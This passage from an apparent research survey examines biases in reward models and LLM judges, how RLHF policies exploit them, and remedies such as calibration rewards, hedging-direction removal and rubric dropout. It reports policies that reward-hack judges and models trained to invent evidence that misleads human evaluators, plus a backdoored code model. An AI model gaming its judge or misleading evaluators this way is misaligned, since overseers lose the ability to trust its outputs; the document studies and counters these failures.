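4. For each candidate, the large model rewrites the wrong answers in a second labeled set, JudgeBench. The candidate joins the list of known biases if the judge makes more errors than before.

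The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, with fewer in the stronger models within a family. The rewrites raised error rates on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 percentage points, and from 41.7% to 52.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Lai and colleagues checked that the rewrites hadn't corrected the wrong answers. The share of "wrong" answers that matched the right one rose from 6.6% to 8.5%, too small a change to explain the result. But some of the biases may be chance findings, because the researchers counted any increase in errors as a bias. The average increase is also somewhat inflated, since they measured it on the same pairs they had used to choose the biases.

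Length complicates this further. On RewardBench, the rewrites raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. They reasonably take the remaining increase as evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. But most of the effect on that benchmark disappeared, either because the answers were shorter or because the cut removed the persuasive text.

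Searching a small judge for biases can reveal weaknesses in larger ones. Lai and colleagues used ten biases found in a 1.5-billion-parameter model to build a harder version of JudgeBench. GPT-4o misjudged 74.7% of its pairs, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 misjudged only 20.4%. The researchers had kept only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, misjudged, so these error rates reflect deliberate selection and don't measure how judges do on ordinary answers.

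Other searches start from a reward model's scores. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), a language model proposes possible biases and refines them over several rounds. This method found that a leading Skywork model often favored answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six candidate biases from 50 scored pairs, including one towards polished or prestigious language. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used a reward model to search for its own failures without a list of suspected features. These methods are good at finding odd preferences that no person would think to test, but someone still has to decide whether a preference, such as one for numbered steps, is a fault.

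### An agent that reads training logs

Reward hacking can also show up as a change in the policy's answers over time. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL training environment, gave an agent the logs of their six runs where hacking occurred and asked it to find when the hacking began. The agent could see each prompt, answer, rubric and overall score, but not how much of the score came from the added bias. It could also write programs to count words or patterns.

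In successful cases, the agent first compared answers from early and late in training to find a suspicious feature. It then counted how often the feature appeared at steps in between and narrowed down when it began to spread. The table compares the best version's estimates with the reference ranges, which reflect different thresholds for deciding that hacking had begun.

| Run | Reference range (step) | Agent's estimate (step) |
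|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478–492 | 482 |
| Instructions, particular words | 115–161 | 132 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301–443 | 383 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460–466 | 454 |
| Medical, particular words | 91–95 | 86 |
| Medical, friendly tone | 68–79 | 75 |

Four estimates fall inside the range, and the other two are only 5 and 6 steps early. A simpler monitor, which judged a few answers from each of 16 steps without comparing steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Showing it the scores didn't help. General coding agents noticed hacking in every run but were less accurate than the specialized agent about when it started, even the one that used the same model. Each search by the specialized agent cost about 5 cents.

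The test included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The added biases were also large and left obvious patterns in the text. Even so, the agent sometimes misdescribed the pattern. In the medical run that rewarded particular words, it labeled the problem as growing length, though it had noticed the closing phrase "feel free". A gradual loss of hedges would be harder to interpret. The agent could easily count how often "I'm not sure" appeared, but a policy that has become more accurate should also hedge less.

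### When nobody knows the right answer

Reference answers, BiasScope and fresh accuracy tests all depend on knowing which answers are right. Evaluators can test a judge without knowing this by changing only an answer's formatting, which shouldn't change the verdict, or by adding an unsupported line such as "this solution is fully verified", which shouldn't raise the score.

Whether a judge treats hedges properly depends on whether the answer is right, so this is harder to check without known answers. Chen and colleagues' method avoids this problem when the judge has evidence to read. Their annotators could see that a sentence claimed more than the evidence supported without knowing whether it was true. Developers can therefore test whether a judge notices that doubt has been removed without justification, even on open scientific questions.

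Developers can also still use log-reading agents and judges with different instructions to choose which answers to send to an expert, though neither can establish how accurate the policy is.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose another warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which needs no second judge or answer key. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question. They then compute how likely the policy would be to write those same answers without seeing the rubric:

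gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The averages are per token. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the criteria as it would with them. If the policy instead learns tricks that fool the judge, its usual answers should stop getting closer to the ones it would give with the criteria.

In all four main runs, the gap tracked the reference panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, that point came in the middle of training, but the training reward kept rising to the end or near it. A developer who ended training when the gap stopped improving would have avoided much of the later hacking.

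However, the gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric. In the run where the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric, the gap kept improving until near the end of training. If a rubric rewards confidence, a policy can satisfy it increasingly well by dropping its hedges.

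## Effects on trained models and on later judges

Preference training tends to make a model more confident, and in one disputed experiment it also made people worse at spotting the model's mistakes. A biased judge is only one possible cause of the added confidence, because models also become overconfident when a program grades them against an answer key. A judge's errors can reach later judges through data that developers reuse. The evidence is direct for some steps in this process and indirect for others.

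### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to answers with high confidence ratings. They also trained policies against a reward model with this bias, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and using proximal policy optimization (PPO). They trained one policy on ordinary prompts. For another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for a confidence rating, so the reward model could reward the rating directly.

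The table averages six tests, each run with and without written reasoning. The last column is the sum of the other two, which equals average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 54.9% | 38.7 | 94% |
| After RLHF | 59.2% | 35.5 | 95% |
| After RLHF with rating requests | 58.8% | 40.3 | 99% |

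Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but this model's calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. Accuracy rose in all nine, while confidence was already too high to rise much. The error rose on five of six tests for a Mistral model that answered without reasoning, by at most 1.7 points.

The policy that practiced giving ratings is better evidence of the judge's influence. Its implied confidence was at least 96% on every test, though it was no more accurate than the other trained policy. Leng and colleagues then repeated this training with a reward model they had corrected for the bias. The resulting policy had lower calibration error on all six tests when it answered without reasoning. Only the reward model had changed, so the original model's bias must have caused part of the overconfidence.

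Training a model to please its evaluators through RLHF can make it more evasive as well as more assertive. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also made misleading language more common. On political questions, unverified claims rose by about 4.2% and weasel words (vague phrases that avoid a firm claim) by about 9.8%.

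### Confidence on easy and hard questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and on spotting made-up answers, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

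To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers had models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current minimum age. The models also stated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables gave the real chance. For the 1-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average when the real chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5% when the real chance was 92.0%.

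People show the same pattern, and it can arise without any reward for sounding confident. If confidence changes only a little with difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The overall gap of 9 points therefore depends partly on how hard the questions were, and harder questions would probably have widened it.

Models that reason before answering did much better on the life-expectancy questions:

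| Type of model | Average stated confidence | Average real chance | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (6 models) | 66.5% | 52.8% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning (5 models) | 53.5% | 54.2% | 3.7 |

Developers usually train reasoning models with a lot of reinforcement learning, so such training doesn't necessarily produce overconfident ratings. But the two groups also differ in other ways, and Michael and colleagues did not test any model before and after RLHF, so their results show how well calibrated these models were without establishing the cause.

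### People who approve more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot, using two small models with 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, were given the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

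The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from public votes on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. The programming reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, not on a learned judge. These tests imitated the quick checks that students had made in a pilot study.

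| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after | People's overall error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 points for the specialized reading reward and by 18.3 points for programming. These rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase. The models' accuracy barely improved, and evaluators spent at least as much time on answers from the trained models as on answers from before training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and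 wrong answers misled people far less often.

After training, the reading model invented evidence that was more convincing and contradicted itself less in its arguments. The programs written after training were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems with the reading task. During training, the software cut the passages so short that GPT-4o classified about 86% to 88% of questions as unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When the critics reran the original set-up, the policies picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

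Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer Llama model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. In a second run, they kept the newer model and written reasoning but restored the original problems with the passages, and accuracy stayed near chance while the reward rose. This is reward hacking under the looser definition, but they don't count it as such because accuracy didn't fall.

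The critics did not repeat the human study or test the specialized reward model. They found less severe truncation in the programming task, where the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, Wen's team defends withholding the passage because it realistically imitates people who have no time to check a long source. It also says many companies still truncate their training data.

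The critique doesn't change the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers from these models. But it does mean that the reading results are no longer good evidence about RLHF in which both the policy and the judge have the information they need. They are better evidence of what happens when neither has it, as in the earlier example of raters who can't check any of the answers.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect faulty programs with a probe that reads the model's internal state. The method had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. It did little better than chance on the RLHF model. Deliberate sabotage may leave a trace in the model's internal state that ordinary mistakes don't.

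A different kind of probe did better on factual questions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers that the model had given with high probability, labeled them right or wrong, and trained probes on them. The probes scored about 77% to 81% in the middle layers of the network. These probes learned from labeled examples of the distinction they were meant to draw, whereas Wen and colleagues' method relied on a model's yes-or-no answers about whether it was helpful.

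### Overconfidence without a biased judge

Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that admitting ignorance is never the best choice under such grading, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Of the influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

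Right-or-wrong grading may explain why models guess, but it doesn't fully explain why they sound sure. An accurate right-or-wrong grader gives "I think it's about 70 °C" the same mark as "It's about 70 °C", so the model gains nothing by dropping the hedge. Leng and colleagues' reward models rated identical answers differently because of their stated confidence, a bias that right-or-wrong grading can't account for.

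Right-or-wrong grading can still make a model's token probabilities overconfident. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. A policy that gives each answer at the matching rate is right this often:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time. A policy that always gives A is right more often than one that sometimes gives another answer, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100%. The model's probabilities then no longer reflect the 40% chance that A is wrong, even though nobody rewarded a confident tone.

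*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B became more overconfident when trained with GRPO on answers that a program could verify. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%.

Huang and colleagues followed a similar change through each stage of training for Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it 22,267 factual questions and looked at the answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The last column is calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers.

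| After this stage | Source of the training signal | Wrong answers at 95% or more | Share of all answers at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | ordinary text | 63 | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | example answers | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | preference comparisons | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | programs that check answers | 852 | 13% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on no more than 5% of these answers. DPO added 363 of the 789 extra confident errors, a little under half. The other two stages, which don't use preference comparisons, added 195 and 231. The stages always came in the same order, so the counts don't show how many errors each would have added alone. The exact increases are also uncertain, because the paper's counts for the original Llama model range from 23 to 63 in different analyses of the same questions.

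*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions. With plain prompts, average calibration error was 6 points before tuning and 19 after it. Putting the same questions in chat format raised it to 22, a smaller increase than the one from tuning.

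Two other studies compare training methods more directly. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one model on identical data in three ways. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 87.9% of the time after imitation training, 80.9% after GRPO and 78.5% after DPO. But *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning gave the most useful confidence signal for picking out reliable solutions once a model had finished reasoning. Training can therefore raise confidence overall while leaving it higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

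Several causes may combine to make trained models overconfident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists incentives to guess and reward models that favor confidence, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds the tendency to agree with users. To separate the causes, researchers could train the same starting model on the same prompts with three rewards: a biased judge, the same judge without the bias, and right-or-wrong grading against an answer key. If the judge's bias is the cause, confidence should rise most under the first reward, even on questions where the model's answer stays the same. If right-or-wrong grading is the cause, guesses should replace "I don't know" under the answer key too.

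Leng and colleagues' corrected reward model provides part of this comparison for numerical ratings. The token-probability studies show that other kinds of training also produce overconfidence. Neither result shows how much each cause contributes to unhedged wording, especially since Ghafouri and colleagues found that assertive language is only weakly related to a model's internal certainty.

### How errors can pass to the next judge

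Developers often reuse the results of one round of training in the next. People or other models compare the policy's answers and label them, and a new judge learns from the labels. Developers may also use the old judge's scores to choose training examples or to decide which model is best.

| Step | What researchers have measured | What this suggests for later judges |
|---|---|---|
| People label the trained policy's answers | Error rates rose by 7 to 16 points in Wen and colleagues' study | A new reward model would learn from less accurate labels |
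| Models label comparisons | GPT-4's choices favored bold text more than people's did (Zhang and colleagues) | Labels would also favor unhedged answers |
| A few biased labels enter the data | Under 1% of added pairs shifted a reward model's format preferences (Zhang and colleagues) | Rare forms of self-endorsement could spread in the same way |
| A smaller judge imitates a larger one | Policies trained against the smaller judges also fooled the larger one (Liu and colleagues) | The smaller judges may have inherited the weakness |
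| Scores rank models | Unfounded refusals and invented requirements earned high Arena-Hard scores (Liu and colleagues) | Developers could choose the wrong model to build on |
| Scores filter training examples | Best-of-n selection favors whatever the judge favors, by calculation | Later models would imitate a more assertive set of answers |

In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers from the model trained with the specialized reading reward. A reward model that perfectly reproduced their labels would be wrong more often than right. The disputed set-up makes this an extreme case, but a smaller decline in label accuracy could still matter. In the earlier example, the judge gave less weight to correctness and more to assurance as the number of pairs raters could check fell.

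When a model provides the labels, the result depends on how developers record its choices. Suppose the old judge compares pairs of equally good answers and has the 0.52-point preference for confident answers from that example. Its scores imply that the confident answer should win 63% of the time.

- If developers draw each label at random with that probability, the assured answer wins about 63 of 100 pairs, and the new judge learns roughly the same preference.
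- If developers always record the higher-scoring answer as the winner, the assured answer wins all 100, and the new judge learns a much stronger preference.

Neither method requires new bias in the data. Discarding the size of the old judge's preference can be enough to turn a mild tendency into a firm rule.

A policy that labels its own answers may also overrate them because they are its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, and the gap was 27 points when the models chose from a scale of words such as "low" and "high". A developer who has a model grade its reply within the same conversation should therefore expect inflated ratings. Placing the reply in the user's message reduces this inflation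 but doesn't remove a preference for confident wording.

Retraining the judge on new human labels for the policy's latest answers should help when the judge's scores don't match what people prefer. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models favored jargon much more than people did, so new labels on answers full of jargon should reduce that preference. New labels won't help when the raters favor the same things as the judge.

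The policy can also remove the evidence that a new judge would need. Suppose every answer now sounds assured. In the two-feature reward model used earlier, the gap between any two answers is:

r(A) − r(B) = a × (correct(A) − correct(B)) + b × (assured(A) − assured(B))

The last term is always zero because both answers are equally assured. The new comparisons can therefore change a, the weight on correctness, but contain no information about b, the weight on assurance. If developers continue training the old judge on these comparisons alone, its bonus for assurance can remain even when every new label is correct. The judge would then penalize a policy that started to hedge again.

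## Changes to the reward that reduce the bias

Developers can correct a judge's preference for confident answers by retraining the judge or adjusting its scores. They can also reward the policy for stating confidence that matches its accuracy. In small experiments, several of these changes made policies better calibrated or slowed reward hacking. Most still rely on the judge to tell good answers from bad ones, so they help least on questions that neither the judge nor its raters can check.

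### Retraining the judge on confidence ratings

Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favor high confidence ratings even on poor answers, proposed two repairs. The first, PPO-M, corrects the reward model before the policy trains against it. It takes preference pairs in which one answer is clearly better and makes two copies of each answer, one with a random high rating and one with a random low rating. Fine-tuning then minimizes:

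loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term is small when the chosen answer scores better with a high rating than with a low one, and the second is small when the rejected answer scores better with a low rating than with a high one.

A judge can't lower both terms with a fixed bonus for high ratings. If it adds b points to every highly rated answer, the loss is −log sigmoid(b) − log sigmoid(−b), which has its minimum of 1.39 at b = 0. The loss can only go lower if the bonus depends on the answer. For example, adding 1 point for a high rating on chosen answers and subtracting 1 on rejected ones lowers the loss to 0.63.

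After this training, the reward model preferred low ratings on rejected answers, and it ranked answers without ratings about as well as before. The table shows results, averaged over six tests, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy that answered without written reasoning. All three runs used prompts that sometimes requested a rating. In the last column, 50% is chance.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Right answer had higher confidence |
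|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 53.8% | 45.9 | 51% |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 37.5 | 56% |
| PPO-C, the second repair | 53.6% | 33.4 | 54% |

Both changes reduced overconfidence without lowering accuracy much, but they did so mainly by lowering confidence in general. The policies' stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. On school mathematics, the PPO-M policy got 12% of the problems right, with a stated confidence of about 96%.

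The same loss also works with DPO. On a common-sense test, it cut a Mistral model's calibration error from 17.7 points to 5.1, though extra training on the same pairs with the ordinary DPO loss also cut it, to 11.6.

PPO-M's weak point is that it treats the answer raters chose as the correct one. The loss therefore trains the judge to reward high confidence when raters chose a confident error, and to reward low confidence when they rejected an accurate but unhelpful answer.

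### Treating confidence as a stake

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence rating from the answer, has the judge score what is left, and then computes:

r = r₀ + w × (r₀ − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the judge's score without the rating, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is 2. The average moves a tenth of the way towards the newest batch's mean at each step. An answer without a rating counts as s = 0.5 and keeps its original score.

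Suppose an answer scores 1 when the average is 2. With a stated confidence of 90%, it earns 1 + 2 × (−1) × 0.4 = 0.2, and with 10% it earns 1.8. The policy therefore earns more by expressing doubt about an answer that the judge scores below average.

With w = 2, the formula simplifies to:

r = average + 2 × s × (r₀ − average)

Higher confidence raises the reward for an answer that is better than average and lowers it for one that is worse. At zero confidence, every answer receives the average reward, while full confidence doubles an answer's distance from the average.

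The bet pays out on the judge's opinion, so the formula goes wrong whenever the judge does. In the Everest example, the judge gave the wrong answer 2.0 and the right one 1.2. With an average of 1.6, the adjusted rewards are:

| Answer | With 90% confidence | With 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (100 °C) | 2.32 | 1.68 |
| Right (about 70 °C) | 0.88 | 1.52 |

The policy earns most by being sure of the wrong answer, and if it gives the right one, it does better to disown it.

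Two other problems would remain even with a more accurate judge. The reward is linear in s, so the best rating is always 0% or 100%, and a policy that expects to be right 70% of the time gains nothing by reporting 70%. The running average also mixes scores from different prompts, although Bradley–Terry scores are only comparable between answers to the same prompt. If every answer to some question scores low, the formula rewards low confidence in all of them, including the correct one.

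### Removing the hedging direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected the judge's treatment of hedges without retraining it. They changed its internal state h, the list of numbers that the final layer turns into a score. The researchers recorded h for the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", using between 500 and about 1,200 examples per dataset. They subtracted the average state without the hedge from the average state with it, and scaled the difference to length 1. The resulting direction, p, represents hedging. They then changed every state before the final layer read it:

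new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how far the state lies along the hedging direction. With α = 1, the formula removes that component completely. If a hedge moves the state 2 units along p and the final layer subtracts 0.9 points per unit, that movement lowers the answer's score by 1.8 points before the component is removed and has no effect afterwards.

The table shows two of the researchers' earlier measures of the bias, before and after the change. A competent judge would score close to 0 on the first and close to 100% on the second.

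| Reward model | Accuracy lost to hedges (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 13% → 64% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 26% → 70% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 5% → 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 5% → 60% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 34% → 46% |

The penalty for a hedged right answer almost disappeared, while judges still often preferred confident errors to hedged ones. Their treatment of hedges also came to depend more on whether they had ranked the answers correctly without hedges. When they had, they still preferred the direct version of the right answer, but when they had not, they now preferred the hedged version in 18 of 20 combinations of judge and dataset, with both exceptions on school mathematics.

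The correction did little harm elsewhere, changing the four recent judges' accuracy on RewardBench 2 by at most 0.6 points. It also worked as intended on ordinary answers. In 257 cases where it changed a judge's choice on that benchmark, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain, with an average of 3.3 out of 10, compared with 2.4 for the answers preferred before.

The right strength varies from judge to judge. A similar test used labels such as "confidence: high" and measured the correlation between the label a judge favored and whether that judge had picked the right answer. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8B Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model. A developer therefore needs some questions with known answers to choose α, though finding the hedging direction requires none.

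This method didn't work on some biases. On questions the judges could answer correctly by themselves, they agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. The judges also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled particular models' writing. Fein and colleagues attribute this to many features that vary with the prompt, which no single direction can capture. They didn't test self-endorsement or invented context, so it isn't clear whether removing a single direction would eliminate a judge's preference for those.

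They also didn't train a policy against a judge with the hedging direction removed. The closest test removed the length direction instead. After that change, the answer picked as the best of 64 for school mathematics problems was correct 62.8% of the time on average, compared with 62.1% before.

### Corrections that overshoot or create another bias

Earlier attempts to stop reward models from favoring long answers overcorrected. Fein and colleagues found that the OpenAssistant model picked the right solution over a wrong one 50% of the time when the right one was concise and 84% of the time when it was padded. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this preference, did worse when the right solution was padded than when it was concise. Removing the length direction raised the accuracy of AllenAI's model on padded solutions from 56% to 76%.

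A correction for one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty to GRPO. The answers became shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, possibly because leaving out hedges and explanations is an easy way to shorten an answer.

Lamparth also proves that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always reveal this. A correction that works, one that overshoots and one that shifts the problem to another bias can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers of a policy trained on the corrected reward. The good results from removing the hedging direction come from fixed answers, so they don't rule out overshooting or a shift to another bias.

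### Rewarding accurate confidence with known answers

When developers have an answer key, they can reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The policy reasons, answers and then states its confidence q, from 0 to 1. Its reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

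Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for that answer. Suppose the policy's answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Stating the true figure of 60% gives the highest average reward, whereas under PPO-C only extreme ratings can be best. If an answer has probability p of being right and the policy states exactly that, the average reward is p². This rises with p, so the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence, because that earns 0.

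Not every calibration score has this property. With the logarithmic score, the second term is the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the actual outcome, which can fall without limit. The answer that is 60% likely to be right then earns 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, even with honest confidence. The policy would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which still earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for other bounded calibration scores with a suitable weight.

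They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the source paragraphs needed to answer. The last two columns show averages across six other tests, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error (points) | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
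| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

This improvement is much larger than either of Leng and colleagues' methods achieved, though the models and tests differ. Confidence also became more informative. On HotpotQA, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% after training on correctness alone. Training on mathematics gave a similar but smaller improvement in calibration, reducing the error from 26 points to 10.

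RLCR needs a known answer to every training question. Damani and colleagues accepted only exact matches on HotpotQA, so their policy couldn't gain from headings or invented context as Su's policy did on the same dataset. If a learned judge supplied c instead, the policy would learn to report the probability that the judge accepts its answer. For a style of wrong answer that the judge accepts 90% of the time, the policy would get the most reward by reporting 90% confidence. The reward also measures confidence only from the separate figure, so a policy could report 60% and still word the answer as a certainty.

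### A calibrated judge without an answer key

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tried to get the benefits of an answer key from a judge that never sees one. Their judge, built by their company FuturixAI, has about 26 billion parameters and works as follows:

1. It reads a problem and an answer, with the question of whether the final answer is correct.
2. An added layer, trained for general decision-making, gives a probability for "correct" and one for "incorrect". The judge writes no text.
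3. The researchers repeat the question with the two options reversed and average the results.
4. They apply Platt scaling, fitted once on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, and use the result as the reward.

The scaling mostly lowered the judge's confidence, turning a raw 90% into about 85%.

They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on competition mathematics for 100 steps, changing only the reward between runs. For comparison, they used the original Qwen model that their judge was built on, with the same prompt and calibration procedure but with its ordinary token probabilities.

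| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, calibrated the same way | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

As a training reward, the decision judge did as well as the answer key, and the comparison with a random reward rules out that any training would have helped. The decision judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign of reward hacking. Across the 25,600 answers the policy wrote in training, its calibration error was 7 points, compared with 14 for the ordinary judge.

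The evidence that better calibration improved the policy is much weaker. The 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge could easily be due to chance. Platt scaling can't change which answer a judge ranks higher. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, which left little to learn from them. The judge's size may explain more of the gain. The judge was about 15 times as large as the policy, whereas the judges in Wang's mathematics runs, which accepted more and more wrong answers, had at most 7 billion parameters. The training was also short, so it may have ended before this kind of failure could appear. Su's policy barely changed for 400 steps before it learned to fool its judge.

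Calibration got worse on harder problems. In a separate 50-step run on the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were correct. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key, a gap that could also be chance. The judge still accepted only 9% to 10% of wrong answers, and this share didn't rise.

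The judge also overestimated how likely code was to be correct. Of the programs it gave more than a 90% chance of being correct, 74% were. Refitting the scaling on 100 labeled programs cut the judge's calibration error from 14 points to 9. A developer therefore needs known answers for each new kind of task, though far fewer than RLCR requires.

### Changing the rubric during training

If the same rubric criteria apply at every step, a policy can keep earning points with one trick. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. The method scores all answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

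Suppose two answers each score 4 points above the average, one with all 4 points from a single criterion and the other with 1 point from each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but the first loses its whole lead half the time and the second loses it one time in 16. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a single trick less reliable than the reward for a generally better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

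Qwen3 policies were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger reference judge, graded their answers to separate test questions. The table shows its average scores late in training, from step 400 to 600.

| Policy's parameters | Subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
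| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science results are fairly convincing because dropout helped at every model size, by up to 7 points. The medical gains could be chance. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, slightly below the run without dropout.

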